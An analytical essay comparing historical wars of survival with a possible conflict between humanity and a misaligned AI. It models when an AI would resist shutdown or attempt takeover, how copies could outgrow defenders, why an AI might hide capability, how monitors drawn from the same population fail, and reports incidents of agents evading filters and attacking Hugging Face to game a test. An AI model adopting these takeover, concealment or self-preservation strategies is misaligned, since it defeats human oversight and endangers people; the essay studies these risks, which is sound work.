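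Neither emperor treated the newcomers as a threat to his empire until it was too late. Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, let Cortés into his capital, Tenochtitlan, and became his hostage. The historian Camilla Townsend argues that he avoided a battle because heavy losses near home would have made him look weak to the peoples he ruled. That fear was reasonable for an emperor who thought his subjects were the main danger. The old story that he took the Spaniards for gods is probably false. Atahualpa, the Inca ruler, had just won a civil war and had a large army nearby when he agreed to meet Pizarro. According to the historian John Hemming, he said after his capture that he had meant to seize the Spaniards himself.

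Other peoples saw the danger differently. The Tlaxcalans, who had fought the Aztecs for decades, first fought Cortés and then joined him. By the final siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. In Peru, supporters of Atahualpa's defeated brother welcomed Pizarro as a liberator. The Spanish later imposed their rule on their allies too. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that most of the evidence about these alliances comes from the Spaniards, who had reason to present their conquest as a just war.

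The Aztec and Inca empires both eventually fought hard. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and defended the city the next year until it was starving. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536 and destroyed four Spanish relief columns, but he could not retake Cuzco, the capital. By then smallpox had killed much of the population, and the invaders had allies, horses and a base in the country.

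Readers objected that disease explains the conquests better than cunning does. Kokotajlo answered that Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from 1507, succeeded without an epidemic. That is fair, but Albuquerque only wanted ports, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. Small forces brought down whole empires in Mexico and Peru, but disease and internal conflict both contributed, so it is hard to say how much the invaders' skill would have achieved alone.

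### What survival stakes do not supply

These defenders had a great deal to lose, but each lacked at least one of four other things.

| | **Saw the danger in time** | **Stayed united** | **Had means of its own** | **Had no acceptable way out** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rhodesia** | Yes | Mostly, though many left | No | No: settlement or emigration |
| **South Africa** | Yes | Partly | Mostly, but needed foreign loans | No: settlement |
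| **South Vietnam** | Partly; Thieu counted on American bombers | No | No | No, for many soldiers: desertion |
| **Afghan Republic** | No | No | No | No: surrender and a safe return home |
| **Assad's Syria** | No | No | No | No: desertion |
| **Aztecs** | No | The city did, the empire did not | Yes | Yes, by 1521 |
| **Incas** | No | No | Yes | No, for some: alliance with Spain |

Unity is the least obvious of the four, because people often assume that a threat to everyone will unite everyone. The survival of a group is not the same thing as the survival of each member. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a chance *q* that his army will hold, whatever he does. If it holds, his country's survival is worth *S* to him whether he stayed or ran away. If he stays, he also gets *h* when the army holds (pay, respect, no punishment) and *d* when it does not (capture or death). If he leaves, he gets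 *l*. He is better off staying if

*q*(*S* + *h*) + (1 − *q*)*d* > *qS* + *l*, which simplifies to *q* > (*l* − *d*)/(*h* − *d*).

*S* drops out, so the country's stake has no effect on his choice. If *d* is 0, *h* is 100 and *l*, the value of running away, is 20, he stays as long as he thinks the chance of holding is above 20 per cent. If the enemy offers him safe passage home and *l* rises to 80, he needs to think it is above 80 per cent. A neighbouring outpost's surrender or a patron's departure lowers *q*, his estimate of that chance, at the same time. An army can therefore fight for years and then dissolve in ten days even though its country's stake hasn't changed.

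Real soldiers are less calculating than this, and many die for their comrades or their cause. Such loyalty raises *h*, and leaders can strengthen it by paying soldiers, feeding them and sharing their danger, but Assad's officers did the opposite.

Relying on a patron for the means to fight is dangerous mainly when the patron can leave suddenly. Sri Lanka bought arms on Chinese credit and won. Ukraine has relied on foreign weapons since 2022, but its own forces saved Kyiv before most of those weapons arrived, and it has many suppliers. Outsiders can sometimes recognize this danger before a war ends. In 2014 General Joseph Dunford, who commanded the international force in Afghanistan, told the US Senate that Afghan forces would deteriorate once foreign troops left, and that only the pace was in doubt.

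The other conditions are harder to judge in advance, and hindsight can make any defeated army look disunited. Whether people see an acceptable way out depends on what they believe at the time, and they may be wrong. HTS reassured minorities during its advance, and it offered conscripts an amnesty after taking Damascus. In March 2025, after Assad loyalists attacked the new government's forces, fighters on the government's side massacred Alawites on the coast. UN investigators estimated that the violence killed about 1,400 people, most of them civilians.

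## Which pattern would a conflict with a misaligned AI follow?

When the Spaniards landed, the Aztecs and Incas were much stronger, but within a few years they were weaker. Comparisons between AI and historical enemies often leave out this kind of change. Some people expect humanity to win because it would be defending its home, which casts the AI as a distant power, like the United States in Vietnam. Others expect the public to lose interest in a slow and confusing conflict, which casts humanity as the distant power. Both could be right about some conflict, but they disagree about which side would benefit from delay.

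The roles depend on who has more material power at the time, whether people believe that defeat would end them, and what the AI would lose. Humanity has nowhere to withdraw to, so it can't be an external power in the full sense, but it can still stop fighting and leave the enemy in place, as Sri Lanka did in 2002. The AI's stakes are harder to judge, because nobody knows whether such a system would want anything in the way people do. Mohseni (2026) avoids this problem in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* by treating a preference as a description of what a system reliably does, which is enough for comparing wars.

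| Situation | Closest war | Who gains from time |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is weak, and humanity fights for survival** | Sri Lanka, 2006–2009 | Humanity, if it removes copies faster than the AI adds them |
| **The AI is weak, and humanity has other priorities** | Sri Lanka's ceasefire after 2002 | The AI, if it can grow without causing alarm |
| **The AI is stronger, and humans are the insurgents** | South Africa while the AI needs human workers, Manco Inca's revolt afterwards | Humans at most for a while, then the AI |
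| **Both sides face elimination** | The German–Soviet war, 1941–1945 | Whichever side replaces its losses faster |

### A weak AI

Suppose a misaligned AI has a few thousand copies running on other people's computers, and governments agree that it threatens human survival. The AI can't win by making them tired of the war. In the endurance formula, the stronger side's cost tolerance is then so high that only the AI's ability to replace its losses matters. The Sri Lankan navy did much to decide the war against the Tamil Tigers by sinking their supply ships, and the equivalent here would be to cut off the AI's access to chips, electricity and rented computers. The Tigers also hoped that a foreign government would save them, and an AI might similarly hope for shelter from a state or company that found it useful.

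The comparison is weakest on recruitment. The Tigers needed years to raise and train a fighter, while an AI can copy itself as fast as it can find computers to run on. It could therefore recover from heavy losses much faster than any guerrilla army.

If governments instead treat the AI as one problem among many, like computer crime, they will go after the copies that do the most damage and tolerate the rest. Removing every copy might mean shutting down data centres that banks and hospitals use, which would do more harm than the copies seemed to be doing. Tolerating them would resemble the ceasefire that let the Tigers run their own courts and collect their own taxes.

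Here the AI's best strategy is almost the opposite of the one Mack described. His insurgents had to keep inflicting losses until the enemy lost the political will to fight. A growing AI doesn't need to make anyone give up, and would be better off doing humans little harm. A large attack might convince people that their own lives were at risk, as the apartment bombings did in Russia in 1999, and then the AI would face an enemy fighting for survival. Britain contained the IRA for decades with a limited effort, but that might not work against an AI that doubled in size every few months.

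### Humans as the insurgents

If the AI becomes the stronger side, people would have to resist it. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, Zweibelson (2026) mentions bands of survivors fighting the machines as one future that pessimists imagine, and notes that several film series use the same plot.

Under Mack's theory, such survivors would have little hope, because the insurgents he studied won by weakening political support for the war in the enemy's country. An AI might have no home public. It might need only computing time to replace a thousand lost copies, and no group would suffer from that loss and start to oppose the war.

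This route might not be completely closed. Dictatorships can also lose political will, through rivalry inside the ruling elite, and a population of AI systems with different goals might do the same. If some of them wanted chips for purposes other than suppressing humans, a long rebellion would give them a reason to disagree. A single AI, or many copies with the same goal, would not have these disagreements.

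Clausewitz's version of wearing out does not need a public. A side stops when the war costs more than its object is worth, and an AI that calculated well might reach that conclusion sooner than a government worried about its reputation. Mohseni's model shows how high the costs would have to be. Let *x* be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let *θ* be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without human help, and let *γ* be the damage people could do if talks failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. An AI that does not care about people will leave them their share only if

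*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

Suppose people need a tenth of the resources. If the AI can produce 80 per cent of its output without them, their work is worth a fifth of its output, which may be enough to protect them. At 95 per cent their work is worth only a twentieth, so they must also be able to destroy more than 5 per cent of its output. An AI that does not need them at all will leave them a tenth of the resources only if they can destroy more than a tenth of its output. Even then, a strong bargainer might give them less, because the condition sets only the most they could get.

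The damage from a rebellion matters in proportion to what the AI can produce. A rebellion that destroys 10 units a year takes a fifth of the output of an AI that makes 50, but only a fiftieth if the AI makes 500. The insurgents would have to increase the damage as fast as the AI increases its output to remain equally troublesome.

While the AI still needs people, the closest comparison is South Africa, where the ANC never threatened the army but the economy depended on black workers. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposes that this dependence would end once an AI population could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks it plausible that this will happen within five to ten years. In an interview with Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she explains that the AIs would need mines, factories, chip plants and power stations,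 and robots to run them all, so that they could carry on if a plague killed everyone. The date is disputed. Ten years seems short to build so much physical industry, because nobody can copy a chip plant the way they copy software.

After that point people would be closer to Manco Inca's position, fighting an enemy that had settled in and had its own supplies. People might also lose without a war. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. An AI could similarly outbid people for land and energy. Mohseni also discusses Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI with no need for humans has less reason to harm them. That is plausible if the AI can get everything it wants elsewhere, but much less so if it wants resources that people are using.

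### When both sides face elimination

A company that discovers a misaligned system will probably retrain or delete it. For a system that acts to protect its goal, either would be total defeat. People might also believe that the AI would destroy them. The war would then be total for both sides, and unequal stakes couldn't decide it. The Soviet Union lost more than three million soldiers in the last six months of 1941, but it raised new armies and won because it could replace men and tanks faster than Germany could.

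But deletion may matter less to an AI than death does to a person. An AI loses little if its successor will pursue the same goal, and it loses less if the company stores it instead of deleting it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would preserve the models it had released, partly because older models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. White South Africans gave up power after they came to believe they would keep their property and their country. An AI might similarly accept a limited loss if it had reason to believe the loss would stay limited.

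The conflict might also be between two AIs, with humans on neither side. Zweibelson begins with an invented story in which an American and a Chinese AI destroy each other within hours in 2030, leaving people with seventeenth-century technology. The humans in that story are bystanders, even though they have more at stake than anyone.

### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks whether humans and AI could reach one. He borrows a model that political scientists use to explain wars between states.

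Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. A war destroys a fraction *d* of it and gives the rest to the winner. If A wins with probability *p*, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). In Goldstein's example, A wins half the time and war destroys a fifth of the pot, so each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than war. (Goldstein's own formula for this range puts both ends at 0.4 here, which must be a mistake.) If A's chance of winning is only 30 per cent, A expects 0.24 and B expects 0.56, so the range becomes 0.24 to 0.44. The range moves with the balance of power, but it never disappears as long as both sides agree on *p* and keep their promises.

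Goldstein thinks both conditions are unlikely to hold between humans and AI. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the pot, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent while humans put it at 30 per cent. Each side then expects to get 0.56 of the pot by fighting, so it won't accept less in a deal. Together they demand 1.12, which is more than the whole pot. With these losses, a deal becomes impossible once the two estimates differ by more than 25 percentage points.

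He gives several reasons to expect disagreement on this scale. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win a war. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and the weapons might be mostly digital. Even developers do not understand how their systems reach decisions. Many people also assume that an AI could only be a tool, so they would put their own chance of victory close to 100 per cent and see no reason to bargain.

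Mohseni also argues that a capable system, whatever its goals, does better by appearing weak if people would halt it once they knew how capable it was. Low test scores would then not be reassuring, and hiding ability would not prove that a system was misaligned. An AI in this position would differ from insurgents, who gain when the enemy knows how much suffering they can bear.

Goldstein's second worry is that shifts in power can lead to war. Suppose there are two rounds with a pot worth 1 in each, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps both pots, less the fifth that the war destroys. Humans would win a war 90 per cent of the time in the first round but only 10 per cent in the second. Attacking in the first round is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, the AI will insist on at least 0.72 in the second round, because it could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72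 from war. Even if the AI let humans have the whole first pot, they would end up with only 1.28. They do better to attack, although the war destroys 0.4 that the two sides could have shared.

If their chance of winning fell only to 60 per cent, peace could bring them up to 1.68 and they would have no reason to attack. Sudden, large shifts are therefore the dangerous ones. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example. He expects AI to improve in jumps as companies train larger systems and use AI to improve AI. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, since some seem to come from the way tests are scored. But even steady progress could be too fast for governments to keep renegotiating terms.

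Some possible deals would shift power. An AI that let people keep an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and so would people who let the AI improve itself. Mohseni reaches a similar result for peaceful relations, where people halt AI development if they expect a worse bargain later, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. A believable promise from the AI would prevent this, but the AI might later outwit whoever enforced it. Mohseni therefore thinks such promises are most likely to work if people secure them while they still have leverage.

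### Limits on war, and guerrilla war within states

Once a war begins, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein assigns each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is best for both, but each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

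The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies solve this problem by using focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to notice, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Most focal points depend on the two sides being alike. Armies, for example, have a reason to spare the enemy's cities because their own side has cities too. An AI might have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres might stand inside human cities, so Goldstein fears that a war could become total even if neither side wanted that.

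He is right that many familiar limits would be missing, but an AI would still have some things to protect, such as power stations and data centres. He suggests matching each human city to a cluster of computers, so that both sides know what they would lose. But in Sri Lanka and Chechnya, both sides had civilians and the laws of war to guide them, and they broke those limits anyway. Giving both sides similar things to lose may do little to restrain a side that thinks it is fighting for survival.

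Goldstein thinks AIs could fight without a government of their own. Recent wars have mostly been civil wars, and he imagines AIs living inside existing states with few rights or none, like an ethnic minority under a hostile government. Even poorly coordinated AIs might manage a guerrilla war that disrupted the state. He thinks weak states are most at risk, and that a successful revolt in one could create an AI state that later fought others.

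The government in such a war would be fighting at home, where governments tend to beat guerrillas. This is mildly encouraging for humans. Weak states also have few large data centres, so AIs that took over such a state would still depend on computers elsewhere. They might gain a safe place to operate, as the Rhodesian guerrillas did in Mozambique, but not much industry.

Goldstein limits all of this to AI with roughly human-level power. He writes that much weaker systems could not threaten anyone and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain, since strategic models do not apply to "humans who step on ant-hills". His argument therefore covers the two situations where the AI is weak, and perhaps the period when power is shifting between the two sides, but not human resistance to an AI that has already won.

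This limit affects his remedies too. He proposes measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, giving AIs a territory (he mentions Antarctica), and granting them rights to own property and make contracts so that both sides gain from trade. Mohseni objects that trade keeps the peace only while it is worth more to the AI than breaking the agreement, and its value falls towards zero as the AI stops needing people. Rights and trade could make the transition safer, but they would not protect people for long afterwards unless the AI also cared about people or people could still seriously damage it.

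### Could human-level AI win by numbers?

Some arguments for a quick AI victory assume a superintelligence that can invent decisive weapons or manipulate anyone. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with ordinary human abilities could win through numbers. He assumed that training the first such system would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The training computers could then supply 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

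The number of copies depends on how much more computing power it takes to train the AI than to run it. If running each copy took ten times as much computing power as he assumed, there would be 30 million copies, still more than the number of soldiers in all the world's armies.

Karnofsky expects that misaligned AIs would mostly behave while companies gave them more work and more machines to control. He compares them to a population that avoids doomed, isolated revolts and waits until it has a real chance of winning. Such AIs would meet Mack's condition that the weak side refuse to fight on the enemy's terms.

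Some people doubt that things would get this far. Zweibelson describes a group he calls "boomers", who expect AI progress to run into limits and think people could in any case cut off a rogue system's power. He thinks they are relying on strategies from an earlier era. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds that AI will stay subservient however intelligent it becomes, because humans set its goals. Cutting the power is a good way to stop an AI that operates in a few known places, but it is a worse option if the AI runs much of the economy, because the people who would have to order the shutdown would also suffer from it.

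Karnofsky's argument assumes only human-level ability, so doubts about superintelligence don't affect it. It is weaker on how quickly a large number of AIs would gain power. His 300 million AIs would at first be outnumbered about sixteen to one by human workers, who could also mine, build and fight. White Rhodesians were outnumbered more than twenty to one but stayed in power for fourteen years because they controlled the army and the economy.

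Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs would coordinate against people. He thinks competition between companies and governments would offer little protection if their AIs preferred one another to humans. He is right about that case, but systems from rival companies might have different goals, and some might side with people. The Aztecs lost partly because the Tlaxcalans preferred the invaders, and a hostile group of AIs could likewise face other AIs that prefer humans.

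### Would waiting help the AI?

A weak side should want a long war only if time changes the balance in its favour. There are good reasons to think time would favour an AI, since companies keep buying chips, running more copies of their models and giving them more responsibility. But companies also replace their models, and people own the chips and power stations and can improve their defences.

The number of AI copies running without permission depends heavily on the difference between their growth rate and the rate at which defenders remove them. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, and each month they add 20 per cent while defenders remove 30 per cent of those running at the start of the month. The total shrinks by 10 per cent a month, to about 2,800 after 12 months (10,000 × 0.9¹²). If the copies instead add 30 per cent and defenders remove 20 per cent, the total grows by 10 per cent a month,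 to about 31,400 (10,000 × 1.1¹²). If defenders can also catch new copies in the month they appear, the totals are about 1,200 in the first case and 16,000 in the second.

These percentages are invented, but they show that defenders don't need to find every copy and that a modest improvement in detection can turn growth into decline. At 10 per cent a month, unauthorised copies would need about nine years to grow from 10,000 to Karnofsky's figure of 300 million. But people have chosen to run most of the AIs in his argument, so keeping unauthorised copies rare would not remove the danger he describes.

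Real growth would be less smooth, because each new copy needs a computer and large purchases attract attention. Removal would be uneven too, since identical copies share the same weaknesses and a new way of detecting one might find most of the others. If defenders removed 90 per cent of the copies at once, the survivors, growing at 10 per cent a month, would need about two years to recover. A guerrilla movement that lost nine-tenths of its fighters would probably lose its will to fight, but the remaining copies might carry on.

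Evaluations suggest that AI agents in early 2026 could not have kept a rogue deployment running against determined defenders. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading models could do many of the tasks involved in copying themselves to new machines, but had trouble making copies that would last. According to a summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, agents at four leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them robust against efforts to shut them down. Companies have released stronger models since these evaluations, and defences may have improved as well. Nobody has published growth and removal rates that would show which is improving faster.

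Defenders may come to rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and Mohseni models the risk of doing so. Misaligned AIs that keep all their resources grow faster than aligned AIs that leave some to people, so they spread unless penalties cancel that advantage. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 10 per cent of their resources, and monitors catch 30 per cent of the misaligned AIs and take half of what they have. The expected penalty is 15 per cent, more than the 10 per cent that aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs spread. In this example, misaligned AIs take over if they ever exceed one-third of the population.

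Waiting for this would be too risky for some misaligned AIs. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might change an AI's goal, and that its developers might replace it with a newer model. A successor with a different goal would be a rival to the AI. In *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, one writer plans an alternative version of the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, in which an AI escapes after discovering that its developers mean to shut it down and use a safer one.

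Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking power now and would have a 40 per cent chance in a year. It should wait only if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of still existing then with the same goal. Companies often replace their leading models within a year, so the first AI to make an attempt might be far from ready, better than people at some tasks but worse at many others. Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether such an AI would weigh the odds sensibly. One expected that any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of success would be quite rational, while another thought that some would act too early and others would wait too long. A third thought that an AI weaker than the rest of the world would try less risky ways to get what it wanted before considering a takeover.

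Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would rather fight than risk being shut down. The AI earns a reward of 1 in each period that it runs, and it values each period at 99 per cent of the one before. If people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in each period, cooperation is worth about 50 to it. Seizing control at once is worth 99, minus any losses from the fight. Fighting is the better choice for the AI if those losses are below about 49. A very impatient AI, which values each period at half the one before, does better to cooperate even if fighting would bring no losses.

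Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, which makes fighting look much better than it is. If failure means deletion, the patient AI needs about a 51 per cent chance of success for a takeover to be worth attempting, even if the attempt has no other downside. He also assumes that the odds never change, so the AI has to fight immediately or not at all. An AI whose chances were improving might do better to cooperate for a while and fight later.

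These numbers depend heavily on the risk of shutdown. If it falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per period, cooperation is worth about 91, and the AI should fight only if its chance of success is at least 92 per cent. An AI that expects people to leave it alone therefore has much less reason to gamble, though it also has more time to grow. If it expects them to delete it soon, it has a reason to act while it is still weak and likely to fail.

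## Would people recognise the danger and pay to stop it?

Whether people would shut down a misaligned AI depends on how sure they are of the danger. Governments have accepted enormous losses when they were sure that defeat would end them. Few people are that sure about AI. Most who worry about it think a disaster is possible but not certain, which justifies much less sacrifice.

The endurance formula gives a rough idea of how much less a government would bear if it doubted the danger. Suppose it has a cost tolerance of 1,000 when it is sure its survival is at stake. If it sees only a 1 per cent chance that an AI threatens its survival, it has reason to bear only about 10. That was the distant power's cost tolerance, so the government will behave like a distant power even if the danger is real. If its estimate rises to 50 per cent, it has reason to bear 500. Resolve against an AI could therefore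 stay low for years and then rise within weeks, perhaps too late to stop it.

Governments fighting for their survival have lost because they saw the danger late, were divided, lacked resources of their own, or had an acceptable way out. People facing a misaligned AI could fail in any of these ways.

### Seeing the danger in time

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND researchers ran four times in 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the American president. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

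The exercise began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried it out. The agents had spread through computer networks around the world and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

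The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to quickly stop China from acting elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. An AI that could make its attack look Chinese would therefore gain a great deal, because the United States would mobilise against the country whose help it most needed, and could hardly ask for that help at the same time.

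The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. But this was an easy test of recognition, because the attack killed people on the first day and the organisers told the players who was responsible after a week. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how officials would respond to an AI that avoided attention.

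A real case came the next year, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had believed they were isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

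OpenAI identified the attackers about as quickly as the organisers did in RAND's scenario, presumably partly because it could examine its own agents' records. The agents' motive made the incident harder to interpret. They had cooperated on a large scale against their developers' wishes, but apparently only to do well in a test, so the incident could support both the view that AI was dangerous and the view that it was merely unreliable.

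Frequent accidents make such incidents less informative. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of the economy. His examples include agents that have leaked private information and deleted companies' code. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly.

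Suppose people think there is a 1 per cent chance that a dangerous AI is at large, and that a certain kind of incident is five times as likely if one is. Three independent incidents would raise their estimate to about 56 per cent. If ordinary accidents are so common that each incident is only twice as likely, three would raise it to only about 7.5 per cent. Better methods of tracing incidents would therefore affect both whom people blamed and how much they were willing to sacrifice.

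Governments also tend to act on crises rather than forecasts. Chorev and Predd (2025) note in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that the attacks of September 2001 reversed President George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that contributes to the mismatch he describes between fast AI progress and slow politics.

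People are better placed than Moctezuma was, because they are arguing about the danger before any AI is known to be strong enough to defeat them. They could recognise a large attack within days, but they might take far longer to recognise the danger from an AI that did little harm while it grew.

### What people gave up in 2026

OpenAI's response to the break-in delayed some of its work. In August it said that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned such run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported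 that month that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

Others called for a general slowdown. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for the means to pace development. On 12 September Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, even if safety reduced growth.

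President Donald Trump disagreed, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". He also said that technology executives had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Six companies signed the agreement on 29 September, but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

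Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of one, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Hours after Amodei's announcement, the leaders of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become.

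These could be the first signs of mobilisation. Amodei asked for laws that would let a regulator stop his company's main product, which companies rarely do, and Anthropic accepted a delay without waiting for a disaster. A country preparing to fight for its survival may also look half-hearted at first. Britain spent less than 3 per cent of its national output on defence in the early 1930s and about half at the height of the Second World War, so its 1933 budget was a poor guide to its resolve.

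The sacrifices were small, though. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the company made no progress for six weeks, it would make about 77 per cent more progress over a full year than the year before (46/52 × 2 = 1.77). In fact, smaller research projects continued. Three weeks before announcing the delay, Anthropic had released improved versions of two models. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after giving it the highest cyber-risk rating on its own scale, although it restricted the model's hacking abilities.

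Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be 12 to 23 per cent of that lead over China. He has a fair point about how far the delay set Anthropic back, but his argument also shows that competition limited what the company would give up. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

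Some people suspected other motives. In September an article from The Conversation, which EconoTimes republished as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), asked whether the call to slow down was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after a record stock market listing that raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors probably did not expect the delay to cost much, though other news may have moved the price. The timing suggests that the company could afford the delay, but it does not show that Amodei was insincere.

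Mack's test is whether people put a danger before every other purpose. In 2026 decision-makers weighed the danger from AI against revenue, national rivalry and the benefits that people expected from the technology, so their commitment was limited in his sense. This may have been reasonable if they thought the danger was real but unlikely. Their limited commitment is weak evidence about what they would do if they became certain. In December 2019 few people would have accepted closing much of the world's economy, but governments did so in early 2020, within weeks of seeing hospitals fill up, and world output fell by about 3 per cent that year.

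### What the public supports

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll on 8 October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it too slow. The pollsters' summary, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), reports that eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

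In another October poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, one in three Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, while 73 per cent saw a high risk that it would hack secure computers and 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs. So a third of respondents gave an answer that implies survival is at stake, at least for humanity as a whole. But people can tick "high risk" without much thought, and respondents may have meant very different probabilities by it.

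The same poll found that 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent thought it was good for them personally, so at least 7 per cent believed both. Like a soldier in a failing army, a person who thinks AI harms society gains little by acting alone, because everyone else will go on using it.

Americans also seem to want to slow AI development but not end it, which was the headline result of a September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Support for slowing it may be as weak as British support for leaving Northern Ireland was. The AP-NORC poll asked how important various goals were, and people can call several goals very important without deciding which to give up.

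Opposition to data centres may matter more. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building new ones in the country, and even more opposed building them near their homes. AI was also an issue in several major races before the midterm elections. Many people object to data centres because of electricity bills or noise rather than the risk of a takeover, but local refusals hurt AI companies whatever the reason. Mack thought anti-war movements worked similarly, with different groups each objecting to a particular burden.

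### Staying united

People often assume that a threat from machines would make human quarrels seem unimportant. The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray tested a mild version of this idea in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), which reports six studies with 3,312 participants. People who were more anxious about robot workers tended to be less anxious about human outsiders. In experiments, participants prompted to think about robot workers showed less prejudice towards other groups. They were more willing to accept members of those groups as leaders or relatives, and they divided wages more equally in a simulated economy. The last two studies suggested that this happened because robots made people think of humanity as a single group.

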